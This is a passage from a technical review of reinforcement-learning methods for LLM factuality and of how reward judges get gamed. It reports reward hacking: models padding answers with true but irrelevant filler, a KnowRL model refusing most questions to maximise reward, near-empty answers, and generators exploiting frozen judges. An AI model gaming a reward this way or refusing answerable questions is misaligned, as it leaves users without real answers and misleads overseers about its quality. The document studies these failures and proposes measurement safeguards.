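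Researchers had trained models using automatic claim checking before VeriScore existed. FactTune scored a model's answers with FActScore, a pipeline that splits biographies into single facts, and used the scores to build preference pairs for DPO. FLAME built similar pairs and also changed the supervised stage before DPO. For questions that call for facts, it trained the model on the model's own answers instead of human ones, because human answers might have trained it to state facts it hadn't learned. FactAlign labelled an answer good if its SAFE score was above the model's average and bad otherwise, and added labels for single sentences.

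FactTune and FLAME scored all their answers before training, partly because checking was slow. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer, which is far too long for reinforcement learning, where every answer the policy writes needs a new score.

### The FactGRPO reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut VeriScore's time to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. They then used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned to write out its reasoning before answering. Their method, known as FactGRPO, gives an answer in the wrong format a reward of −1. Any other answer earns

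$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}\{y \succ y_{\text{ref}}\}$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The added 1 also discourages very short answers. An answer whose only claim is correct scores 0.5, while one with 12 correct claims out of 20 scores 0.57.

The second term rewards detail. It grows with the number of supported claims, but each extra claim adds less than the one before. The last term rewards relevance and general quality. A language model compares the answer $y$ with a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy receives $\mu$ if the language model rates $y$ higher.

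Chen and colleagues trained versions of the model with different terms switched on. The table gives averages over six question sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
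| Precision, relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model was trained on precision and relevance, without a detail term. Its precision rose by 23.1 points, and it made 23% more supported claims than the untrained model.

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It had filled its answers with true but general statements. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

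The relevance term seems to have helped, at least by GPT-4o's judgment, which is a little surprising given how small it is. Suppose an answer has 12 supported claims out of 20 and the policy adds ten true but irrelevant ones. The first term rises from 0.57 to 0.71, so the policy gains more than it loses even if the padding removes the whole relevance bonus of 0.1. One possible reason the term still helped is that the policy can also raise precision in other ways, and the bonus favored those.

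Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO. It reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. They credit their better result to the reward and to online training together. The DPO pairs were ranked on precision alone, though, so the gap in win rate may owe more to the missing relevance term than to DPO. (GRPO without that term won 43.5%.)

Chen and colleagues scored the model with a somewhat different judge from the one used in training. Llama-3.3-70B extracted and checked the claims in training, and the original VeriScore models did so for the final scores. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B judged relevance in training, and GPT-4o judged it afterwards. This is good evidence that the policy didn't merely exploit one model's quirks. But both versions of VeriScore define a supported claim in the same way and rely on web search, so any fault in that definition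 would inflate both scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they didn't have people check the answers because they estimated it would cost about $4 per answer.

### A binary reward and one without retrieval

The binary retrieval-augmented reward scores the whole answer at once instead of counting claims. A verifier checks the answer against retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. Unlike VeriScore, this reward doesn't penalize claims that the documents don't mention. Like the minimum rule for combining claim scores, it favours answers with fewer claims. A refusal contradicts nothing, so only a KL penalty or some other restraint keeps the policy from refusing everything.

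*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared this binary reward with a FactGRPO-style one, scoring the results by VeriScore's $F_1$ with GPT-5 as the checker. On Llama-3.1-8B, the FactGRPO-style reward raised the score from 61.5 to 68.0, and the binary reward raised it to 68.1. On Qwen3-14B, the gains were 1.7 and 1.0 points respectively. On the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, neither reward changed the score by as much as a point. Both rewards were baselines for the paper's own method, so Luo and colleagues had less reason to tune them carefully. Still, the results suggest that the gain depends heavily on the starting model.

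The KLCF reward needs no retrieval during training because the searching is done beforehand. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-14B answer each training question eight times, then used Qwen2.5-72B to check the claims in those answers against Wikipedia. They turned the important supported claims into a checklist for each question, with 11 items on average. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a small classifier that estimates whether a claim is true without being given any evidence.

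During training, the policy's answer states $c$ of the checklist items correctly, contradicts $x$ and omits $m$. The factual part of the reward is

$$\kappa\,\frac{c}{c+x+m} + \gamma\,\frac{c}{c+x} + \mu\,\bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the classifier's average score over all the claims in the answer. The best weights were ¼, ¼ and ½. With 6 items right, 2 contradicted, 3 omitted and an average score of 0.8, the reward is 0.72. Smaller terms reward general quality and punish excessive length.

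Li and colleagues found that the reward needed both the classifier and the checklist to improve precision and recall together. Training with only the classifier raised Qwen2.5-14B's FActScore from 46.8% to 69.6%, but recall on one set of questions fell from 0.66 to 0.37, and on another set GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers only 15% of the time. Training with only the checklist led the model to cover more facts, but its precision fell slightly on three of the four benchmarks. Training with both raised FActScore to 61.2% and also increased recall.

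When Li and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of the model, it improved mostly by making more correct claims. On LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, recall rose from 0.41 to 0.69, while precision rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%.

The three rewards differ a good deal in how far the training judge was from the one that scored the results.

| Reward | Supplied the training signal | Scored factuality |
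|---|---|---|
| FactGRPO | VeriScore steps run by Llama-3.3-70B | Original VeriScore models |
| Binary reward, as Luo and colleagues ran it | Verifier looking for contradictions in retrieved documents | VeriScore run by GPT-5 |
| KLCF | Checklist and classifier built from Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts | Qwen2.5-72B |

KLCF comes closest to using the same judge for training and evaluation. It trained the policy using a classifier built to predict Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts, then used Qwen2.5-72B to evaluate the results. The training did not use Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts on the policy's own answers.

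### Five methods rebuilt

Amatya and colleagues (October 2026) independently rebuilt five of these methods: FLAME, FactAlign, FactGRPO, KnowRL and FAITH. KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions with known answers. KnowRL gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus rewards for format and for facts in the reasoning. FAITH estimates whether the model can answer correctly, adds that estimate to the prompt, and adjusts the reward based on it.

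They first tried to repeat each published experiment as closely as the released code and data allowed. None reproduced in full.

| Method and measure | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography score compared with ordinary training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in $F_1$ after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
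| FactGRPO, biography precision | +21.2 | +1.1 |
| FAITH without its retrieval stage, precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Several of these differences have ordinary explanations. FLAME's reward models were never released, so Amatya and colleagues had to substitute others. They retrained FactAlign without the general-purpose data the original included, and FactAlign's own paper reports a small loss without that data. When they tested the released FactAlign model, it did beat its starting model, by 2.7 points.

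KnowRL's figures are the most misleading in the table, although they look like the best match, because the reported accuracy leaves out refusals. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, the starting model refused 10% and got nine right. The released KnowRL model refused 93% and got two right. Its reported accuracy was still nearly three times as high, at 5.7%, because it attempted only 35 questions.

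This outcome is predictable from KnowRL's reward. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $3p-1$ points on average for an attempt and 1 point for a refusal, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. On questions this hard, $p$ is a few percent. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the time. Only the run that used both the paper's learning rate and its supervised first stage avoided this.

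### One model and one benchmark

The published results are hard to compare because the five papers don't all use the same starting model or test set. Amatya and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods. They used GPT-4o to grade the resulting models' answers on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and VeriScore to score their long answers to two sets of prompts. One set contains requests for biographies, and the other, Alpaca-Fact, contains varied questions that call for facts.

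No method did substantially better than the untrained model on any of the four. The table shows the results for the biographies. For the last two columns, a language model removed irrelevant claims from the supported ones.

| | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | $F_1@20$, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4 |
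| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6 |

Only two of the improvements were statistically significant. One is FactGRPO's small rise of 1.7 points in the last column, and its significance depends on setting $K$ at 20, the median claim count of an earlier group of models. When Amatya and colleagues added their final FactGRPO run to the group, the median rose to 23, and the gain was no longer significant at that value.

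The other is FAITH's precision on relevant claims, which is nearly 9 points above the untrained model's. FAITH achieved this by writing biographies that averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model, and contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. Writing so little lowers $F_1$ but not precision.

FAITH's reward didn't cause the collapse in length. The biographies were already three words long after the supervised stage, in which the model imitated short reference answers, and reinforcement learning left them that way. The FAITH paper presents the method as a general one for factuality, so long answers are a fair test of it, though it wasn't really built for them.

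On the short questions, TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH, while the other three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model. With FLAME, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the model attempted fewer questions and its correct answers fell from 34 to 32 out of 1,000, a mild version of what happened with KnowRL.

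### True claims about something else

In a FactGRPO run without the relevance term, Amatya and colleagues asked the model for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the career of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

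Amatya and colleagues call such supported but irrelevant claims "filler", and found that FactGRPO's reward rises with the amount of filler in an answer. Adding the relevance term made no measurable difference. The term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3, too little to outweigh the precision term.

They describe this as reward hacking. The reward can be hacked, but their own figures are weak evidence that training taught the model to do it. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the 36% to 46% range for methods that answered at length. Removing irrelevant claims reduced the number of supported claims in biographies by about 11% for FactGRPO and about 12% for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact the reductions were 25% and 20%, which suggests slightly more filler after training. Better evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' longer runs, in which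 the win rate fell below 50% when they left out the relevance term.

Amatya and colleagues also scored each method's answers with the other methods' rewards. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward gave FactGRPO's answers the highest scores, but only because all the others failed its format check. So a high score on one of these rewards is a poor predictor of the score on another, even though all are supposed to measure factuality.

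### How much the measurement matters

Changing the factuality measure affected the scores more than changing the training method. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for the methods that gave long answers.

The choice of evidence mattered even more. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%. The articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, presumably because one article contains less information than the web. FactGRPO also went from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it, so whether the method works depends partly on the source of evidence.

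Other choices have similar effects. Two VeriScore runs on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. The same biographies from the untrained model score 33 on $F_1$ when $K$ is 29 and 44 when $K$ is 5. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model as the grader changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, although FactGRPO and FAITH still did badly.

Two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They read the search results and decided whether these supported each claim, counting it as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. They agreed on 78% of the claims (a kappa of 0.50), which shows how hard the task is. Both thought 24 of the 300 weren't really claims.

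On the claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Most of its errors are therefore false rejections, and its precision figures are probably too low. If those two rates held for the untrained model's biographies, their true precision would be about 57%, not 35%. This estimate is rough because the researchers balanced the sample between accepted and rejected claims and between relevant and irrelevant ones, and it leaves out the claims on which the two disagreed.

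The 97% is reassuring about the danger of false claims being accepted. A claim that VeriScore accepts usually has real support, whereas the entailment classifier that trained the XSum summarizers passed most of the summaries that raters rejected. A policy rewarded by VeriScore therefore has less to gain from disguising false claims and more to gain from choosing true ones that are easy to find on the web, whether or not the user asked for them. But most of the audited answers came from models that training had barely changed. A policy trained against VeriScore for much longer might have learned to make more false claims that it accepts.

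The relevance filter has the same bias as VeriScore. It was right on 99% of the claims it kept but 55% of those it removed, so the drops in precision after filtering are upper estimates. These figures support VeriScore's criticism that relevance checks remove too much.

### Limits of the reproduction

The training was much lighter than in the original papers. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its average reward barely rose, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. The run therefore can't show what happens to factuality when the reward rises. Amatya and colleagues accept this and say that the run tests a tenth of the training budget, not the method.

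They also trained small adapters, which are extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, while Chen and colleagues trained the whole model. They used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and trained it once with each method on the common benchmark, so the variation between runs is unknown. For FLAME, they reused training answers written by a different model, although the method's main idea is that a model learns from its own answers.

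Luo and colleagues gained about six points with a similar reward on a version of the same Llama model, which suggests that longer or fuller training would have helped FactGRPO. But that gain was also measured with VeriScore, so it could include irrelevant claims. The reproduction is strongest where it doesn't depend on the training budget, as with the released KnowRL model that refused 93% of questions.

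Amatya and colleagues wrote to the developers of all five methods about mismatches between their papers and released code. By publication, only FAITH's developers had replied. They supplied some missing training data and confirmed that they no longer had one of the configuration files.

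## Whether a second judge, an ensemble or an updated judge helps

A team that trained a model on one judge's scores can evaluate it with a different judge, which changes only the measurement. The team can also change the training, by combining several judges into one reward or by retraining the judge as the model's outputs change. All three remedies depend on a source of labels that doesn't repeat the original judge's mistakes.

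### How much a held-out judge removes

When a team selects outputs with a noisy judge, only part of the gain in that judge's scores is real. How much of the false part a held-out judge removes depends on whether the two judges make the same errors. For every point that the selecting judge's average rises, the held-out judge's average rises by

$$\frac{1+rv}{1+v}$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the errors divided by that of the true scores, and $r$ is the correlation between the two judges' errors. This assumes that each score is the true score plus an error, that true scores and errors are normally distributed, that the judges are equally noisy, and that errors are unrelated to the true score. If $v$ is 0.5, a held-out judge with unrelated errors would show only the real gain of 0.67 points, while one whose errors correlate at 0.5 would show a gain of 0.83 points. In general, the held-out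 judge removes a share $1-r$ of the false gain.

Judges can make correlated errors because they share training data or criteria. MiniCheck was trained partly on Adversarial NLI, the dataset used to train the original TRUE model, so a team that used TRUE to guide training and MiniCheck to evaluate would not have fully separate judges. Two judges that don't check relevance will both accept an answer padded with true statements about something else.

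Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a large T5 trained on the same preference data as the reward judges, and with PaLM 2, a prompted Google model not trained on those data. PaLM 2's ratings revealed more reward hacking, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. The large T5 was more accurate than any of the reward judges on ordinary test data, but this did not prevent it from sharing their errors.

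### Metric interference in translation

Machine translation is a good place to study this problem because it has many automatic metrics and a yearly competition with human ratings. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "metric interference" for cases where researchers use the same metric, or a related one, both to develop a system and to score it.

They first trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. For English to Chinese, each metric's highest score went to the system trained on the data that metric had selected. Filtered data beat random data on most metrics, so the improvement was probably real, but the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

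The distortion was larger when a metric chose among 20 finished translations of each sentence. This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, scores each candidate using the others as reference translations and picks the one with the best average. The table gives average scores for English to Chinese.

| Metric doing the scoring | Ordinary output | COMET chose | BLEURT chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.1 |
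| BLEURT | 72.9 | 72.6 | 74.3 |
| CometKiwi | 81.2 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
| xCOMET | 87.3 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| chrF | 43.2 | 39.8 | 38.9 |

The first four metrics are neural networks, many of them trained on similar data, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. Readers can't tell from these averages whether the chosen translations were better. A good translation worded differently from the reference also loses points on chrF.

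Pombal and colleagues compared scores sentence by sentence. When they replaced a 7-billion-parameter translator with a 70-billion-parameter one, without using a metric to guide the change, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences. When they used COMET to choose the output, that share fell to about 63%, and for roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF didn't change, COMET still rose by almost two points on average.

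COMET scores were also too high relative to chrF when the output was chosen using BLEURT. The effect was weaker, but it appeared even though the output had not been optimized for COMET. The two metrics' scores for individual sentences correlate at 0.75, so a translation that scores too high on BLEURT will often score too high on COMET.

In the 2024 competition, COMET scores were also inflated relative to human ratings, so the problem was not only with chrF. Tower-V2, which used COMET to choose its outputs, came first in all 11 language pairs in the automatic ranking, but not in all 11 in the human ranking. The organizers had already avoided scoring Tower-V2 with COMET itself by basing the automatic ranking on an average of MetricX and a version of CometKiwi.

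### Correcting the interfering metric

MintAdjust, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose, needs no human labels. It trains a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict COMET from chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. The training translations come from a system that no metric has influenced. The forest's prediction then replaces the affected system's real COMET score. If the other four scores normally go with a COMET score of 84 and COMET gives 88, the corrected score is 84.

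The correction improved on uncorrected COMET only slightly. Pombal and colleagues calculated the confidence that one system beats another from each metric's scores, then measured how closely it matched the confidence from human ratings, with 1 as a perfect match. Over all comparisons involving Tower-V2, the result was 0.8278 with the correction and 0.8277 without it. Against the strongest competitors, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 0.685 and 0.678.

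Replacing COMET with a single other metric gave slightly worse results than keeping it (0.820 with xCOMET and 0.822 with MetricX). The correction did better, at 0.866, when it was trained on translations from many systems and used only reference-based metrics. But that was the best of 18 variants tried on the same competition data, so some of the improvement may be luck.

Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics used for the prediction are also somewhat distorted, so the correction can remove only the error specific to COMET. A factuality team could build the same kind of model from several entailment classifiers, but if they all score copied text too high, the predicted score for that text will also be too high.

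### When the gain is real and when every metric misses the failure

Gains on held-out metrics can match human judgment. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used CometKiwi to pick the best of up to 1,024 translations and scored the results with other metrics. For six pairs of well-resourced languages, the held-out neural metrics generally rose. Four bilingual annotators also rated 50 English–Japanese passages for each model size. The average rating rose from 45.7 to 62.2 out of 100 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest.

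For English to Icelandic, the neural metrics also rose steadily, but many of the translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. Neither CometKiwi nor the held-out neural metrics penalized this enough. BLEU and chrF++, which count overlap with a reference, fell for every model except the largest.

Simple metrics are not necessarily more reliable. On the well-resourced languages, BLEU never ranked a small model with 1,024 candidates above a larger model with one, but the Japanese annotators often did. Disagreement between very different metrics is a good reason to read the outputs, but it doesn't show which metric is wrong.

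### A judge from another model family

In one recent case, the gain was larger on an outside judge's scores than on those of the judges used in training. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, studied an agent that searches a fixed set of documents and writes reports with citations. They had another model rewrite the agent's instructions and left the weights of the agent's own model, GPT-5.4, unchanged. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and whether each cited page existed, was relevant and supported the claim. Two smaller OpenAI models judged relevance and support.

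On 12 tasks, the gain was 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 with those judges and 0.129 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. If judges from the agent's own family had inflated the result, we would expect their scores to show the larger gain.

Leniency could explain the difference. In a blind check of 45 citations, one of the researchers disagreed with the OpenAI judge of factual support on nine. In seven of those, the judge had accepted a source that was only related to the topic. A judge that passes more unsupported citations shrinks the measured difference between two systems.

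But 12 tasks are far too few to establish that. On the full test of 500 tasks, the change in reward per task had a standard deviation of about 0.32. With the same spread, an average over 12 tasks has a margin of error of roughly 0.18, which is larger than either gain. Each judge also agreed with the researcher on factual support 80% of the time. The comparison gives no sign that a shared model family inflated the gain, but it can't rule out a modest effect.

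Choosing among prompts on a small set of tasks caused a clearer distortion. The winning prompt scored 0.202 above the original on the 24 validation tasks used to choose it, but only 0.079 above it on 500 tasks about other topics, with the same judges both times. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of memorized training questions and answers, but these earned no extra reward even on the questions they covered. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to picking a winner from noisy scores on few tasks. Using a held-out judge therefore doesn't remove the need to test the chosen prompt on held-out tasks.

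The evaluation can use a different test as well as different models. In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reason about medical images and then choose an answer. During training, MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, checked whether the reasoning fitted the image, addressed the question, supported the answer and was free of inventions and contradictions. The small model earned the reasoning part of its reward only when its answer was correct.

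To measure consistency, the researchers gave three other models the question, the options and the reasoning, but withheld the image and the trained model's answer. Each of the three inferred which option the reasoning supported, and an output counted as consistent if the majority's choice matched the trained model's answer. 93.7% of outputs were consistent when training rewarded only correct answers, and 97.3% were when it also rewarded good reasoning.

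That gain is unlikely to come from quirks of MedGemma, since the evaluation used other models and a different task. But the evaluation is narrower because the panel doesn't see the image. The panel can't notice an invented shadow on a lung if that shadow supports the stated answer, so consistent reasoning may still be unfaithful to the image.

### Training on an ensemble

An ensemble combines several judges' scores into one reward. Suppose five judges score an unsupported summary at 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, the median 0.3 and the minimum 0.2. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, which penalizes disagreement, gives 0.17. But if all five judges give the summary 0.95, each of these rules also gives 0.95.

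Averaging helps only with errors that differ between judges. If $k$ judges have errors of variance $v$ that correlate at $r$, the error in their mean has variance

$$v\left(r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, 60% of the variance remains. With a hundred judges, about 50% remains.

The 2023 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues are still useful, although their judges were small by current standards. They built ensembles of five from their 25 judges of each size. The members of each ensemble differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed.

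For summaries of Reddit posts, where the judges predicted human preferences, the best results came from ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. When the largest judges chose among candidate summaries, the summary chosen by these ensembles beat the model's ordinary output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single judge. The large T5, rather than people, determined which summary was better.

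On the factuality task, where the judges were entailment classifiers, ensembles helped only slightly, and the type of ensemble made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the policy found a simple way to score well with every judge, which was to write less. Summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers, whether one judge or five supplied the reward.

The judges may have been right about those summaries. A short summary without numbers contains fewer claims that could be false, so five perfect entailment judges would also accept it. Adding judges can reduce errors in measuring support, but a reward based on support would still not measure detail.

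Ensembles also fail when judges make the same mistake on unfamiliar text. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members tend to disagree about outputs near the boundary between good and bad, which makes disagreement a useful warning there. But training can move a policy far from that boundary, to text on which all members extrapolate in the same way. For instance, a reward for helpful dialogue raised the share of answers formatted as lists to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of the preferred answers in the training data.

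Later work on translation is no more encouraging about using ensembles for evaluation. Pombal and colleagues compared metrics with human ratings, and an average of four metrics, modelled on the 2024 competition's automatic ranking, scored 0.820, below COMET alone. However, they cite a 2024 study in which scores agreed better with human judgments when translations were chosen with an ensemble instead of one metric.

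### Updating the judge on its own labels

A frozen judge can become outdated without getting any worse at its original task. Chen and Pan (2026) demonstrated this in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* with models that can both create and interpret images. The part that interprets images scored how well each new image matched its prompt, and that score was the reward.

When the judge was frozen, its scores rose during training while the images got worse. The generator lost 7.6 points on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain what the prompt asked for. The images still looked ordinary, but they might show a van instead of a white truck, or a cat facing the viewer instead of looking out of a window.

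On a fixed set of matched good and bad images from before training, the frozen judge's AUC stayed at 0.812 throughout, because neither the judge nor the images changed. But on the policy's current images, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and an outside panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Rechecking a judge on its old validation set therefore won't reveal this kind of failure.

The panel consisted of three models trained to predict human preferences. Rank correlation can also fall because the outputs have become closer in quality, but the loss on GenEval makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

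Chen and Pan then tried updating the judge. After each of five rounds of 2,000 training steps, they retrained it on the policy's current images, using the judge's own verdicts as labels, and froze it again. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly each time, but peak agreement fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

The invented factuality judge from the drift example shows why. At its worst, it passed 90% of supported outputs and 80% of unsupported ones, and 60% of the policy's outputs were supported. If the team used it to label 1,000 new outputs for its own retraining, it would label 860 as "supported", and 320 of those would be unsupported. The judge would then be retrained on the same mistakes that the policy had learned to exploit.

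### Updating it with labels from outside

Adding a small number of outside scores worked much better than self-labelling. Chen and Pan let the judge follow the policy's early changes for 250 steps, froze it, and then replaced the judge's score with the panel's for some of the images.

| Reward | Images scored by the panel | GenEval | Change in panel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.495 | – |
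| Frozen judge only | None | 0.449 | −0.52 |
| Frozen judge and panel | 1 in 16 | 0.544 | +0.12 |
| Panel only | All | 0.515 | +1.39 |

The last row also reports a recent test of an ensemble as a reward. Training on the panel alone raised the panel's own score by far the most, but raised GenEval by only two points. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in goals instead of reward hacking, because the panel also measures visual appeal and GenEval does not. The best version of the method, which also scored noisy versions of each image and chose carefully which images to send to the panel, reached 0.602.

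The outside scores correct the reward directly. The judge stayed frozen, so these results don't show that outside scores repair it. Kulkarni and Fazli (2026) did update the judge in *Video-FLAIR*, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks whether a video model's reasoning fits what is on screen. Every 100 training steps, they retrained it on up to 2,000 pairs of responses, one with a high total reward and one with a low total reward.

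The correctness of the final answer dominates that total, so a response that the judge scores highly but that gets the answer wrong still loses. The judge's own score is also part of the total, so a little circularity remains. Video-FLAIR improved on its starting model by 4.8 points on two video benchmarks, but that gain reflects the whole method, not the updates alone.

Most factuality work has no answer key that covers every claim, so the equivalent outside signal would be gold labels on the policy's latest outputs. If annotators read a random 500 outputs from the drifted policy in the example, they would find about 200 unsupported, including 160 that the judge had passed. Those 160 would be the most useful examples for retraining the judge, but self-labelling would mark them all as supported.

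Neither Chen and Pan nor Kulkarni and Fazli used fresh human labels, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The policy will keep changing after the update, and its outputs may expose new weaknesses in the judge, so annotators would have to repeat the labelling at intervals. The labels used for retraining can't also be used for the final test.

### What an update does to comparisons over time

Updating the judge removes the main advantage of a frozen one, which is that scores from different dates are comparable. Suppose the old judge passed 80% of last year's model's outputs, and the new judge passes 85% of this year's. If the new judge passes 83% of last year's outputs, then three points of the five-point gain come from the change of judge.

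Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured such changes for three families of prompted judges that scored a fixed set of machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge of version $v$ as

$$s_v(x)=g_v\big(w_v^{\top} z(x)+b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the qualities of proposal $x$, such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ sets their weights, $b_v$ is an offset, and $g_v$ turns the result into a score. A new offset shifts all the scores, which a simple conversion can undo. New weights change the order of the proposals, so the new scores can't be calculated from the old ones. If $g_v$ becomes nearly flat, the judge gives almost every proposal the same score.

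Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly made the judge more lenient. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. That may well make it the better judge, but no single adjustment can convert one model's scores to the other's. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific justification for each.

Changing the judge's version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Some of this was noise, because rescoring with the same version also changed the list, but the new version added between 12 and 35 percentage points beyond that. For Qwen and Gemma, a linear conversion fitted on the whole pool explained less than 8% of the differences between individual proposals.

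Zhang and Yang recommend running both the old and new judges on a stratified sample of known cases before switching, which takes about 200 judge calls. They advise rejecting the new judge if its scores have collapsed, rescoring everything if the ranking has changed, and converting the old scores only if the scores have merely shifted. However, they chose the cutoffs for these decisions after seeing some of their data, and their subject, research proposals, is more subjective to judge than factual support. With a small factuality classifier, keeping all old outputs and rescoring them is often simplest because it takes so little compute.

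### A protocol for measuring the gain

Before training, the team should record each judge's base model, training data and definition of support. The reward judge and the held-out judge used for evaluation should come from different model families and have different training data. Both should apply the criterion the team cares about, since a held-out judge with the wrong criterion will precisely measure the wrong thing. The team should then fix the held-out judge's version, prompt and threshold.

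The team should also avoid using the held-out judge to make decisions during training. If the team saves 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the highest held-out score, that score will be too high because it was used to select the model. The team can use one set of prompts and judges to choose the checkpoint and another to evaluate the released model.

The starting model and the trained model should both answer the same prompts, on topics that didn't appear in training. Annotators then label a random sample of each model's outputs, mixed together, without knowing which model wrote which. With 500 labels per model and true rates near 85%, the estimated difference has a margin of error of about 4.4 points if the samples are independent. That is precise enough to confirm a ten-point gain but not a two-point one. Statistically corrected judge scores can narrow the margin, provided the team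 estimates the judge's errors separately for each model.

The same labels show whether training changed the judges' error rates. If the held-out judge passes a larger share of unsupported outputs after training, either it isn't independent enough or the remaining errors are harder to spot.

The team should report factuality scores alongside the average answer length, the number of claims and supported claims per answer, and the share of questions the model declined. It should also report both accuracy on attempted questions and the number of correct answers because, as the KnowRL results showed, the first can rise while the second falls.

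If the trained model writes much shorter answers, the team should also instruct the starting model to write at that length and have annotators label a sample of its answers. Where a source document is available, the team should add a similar control that copies from it as much as the trained model does. In a long training run, annotators should label samples from several checkpoints, because true factuality can peak and then decline while the reward is still rising.
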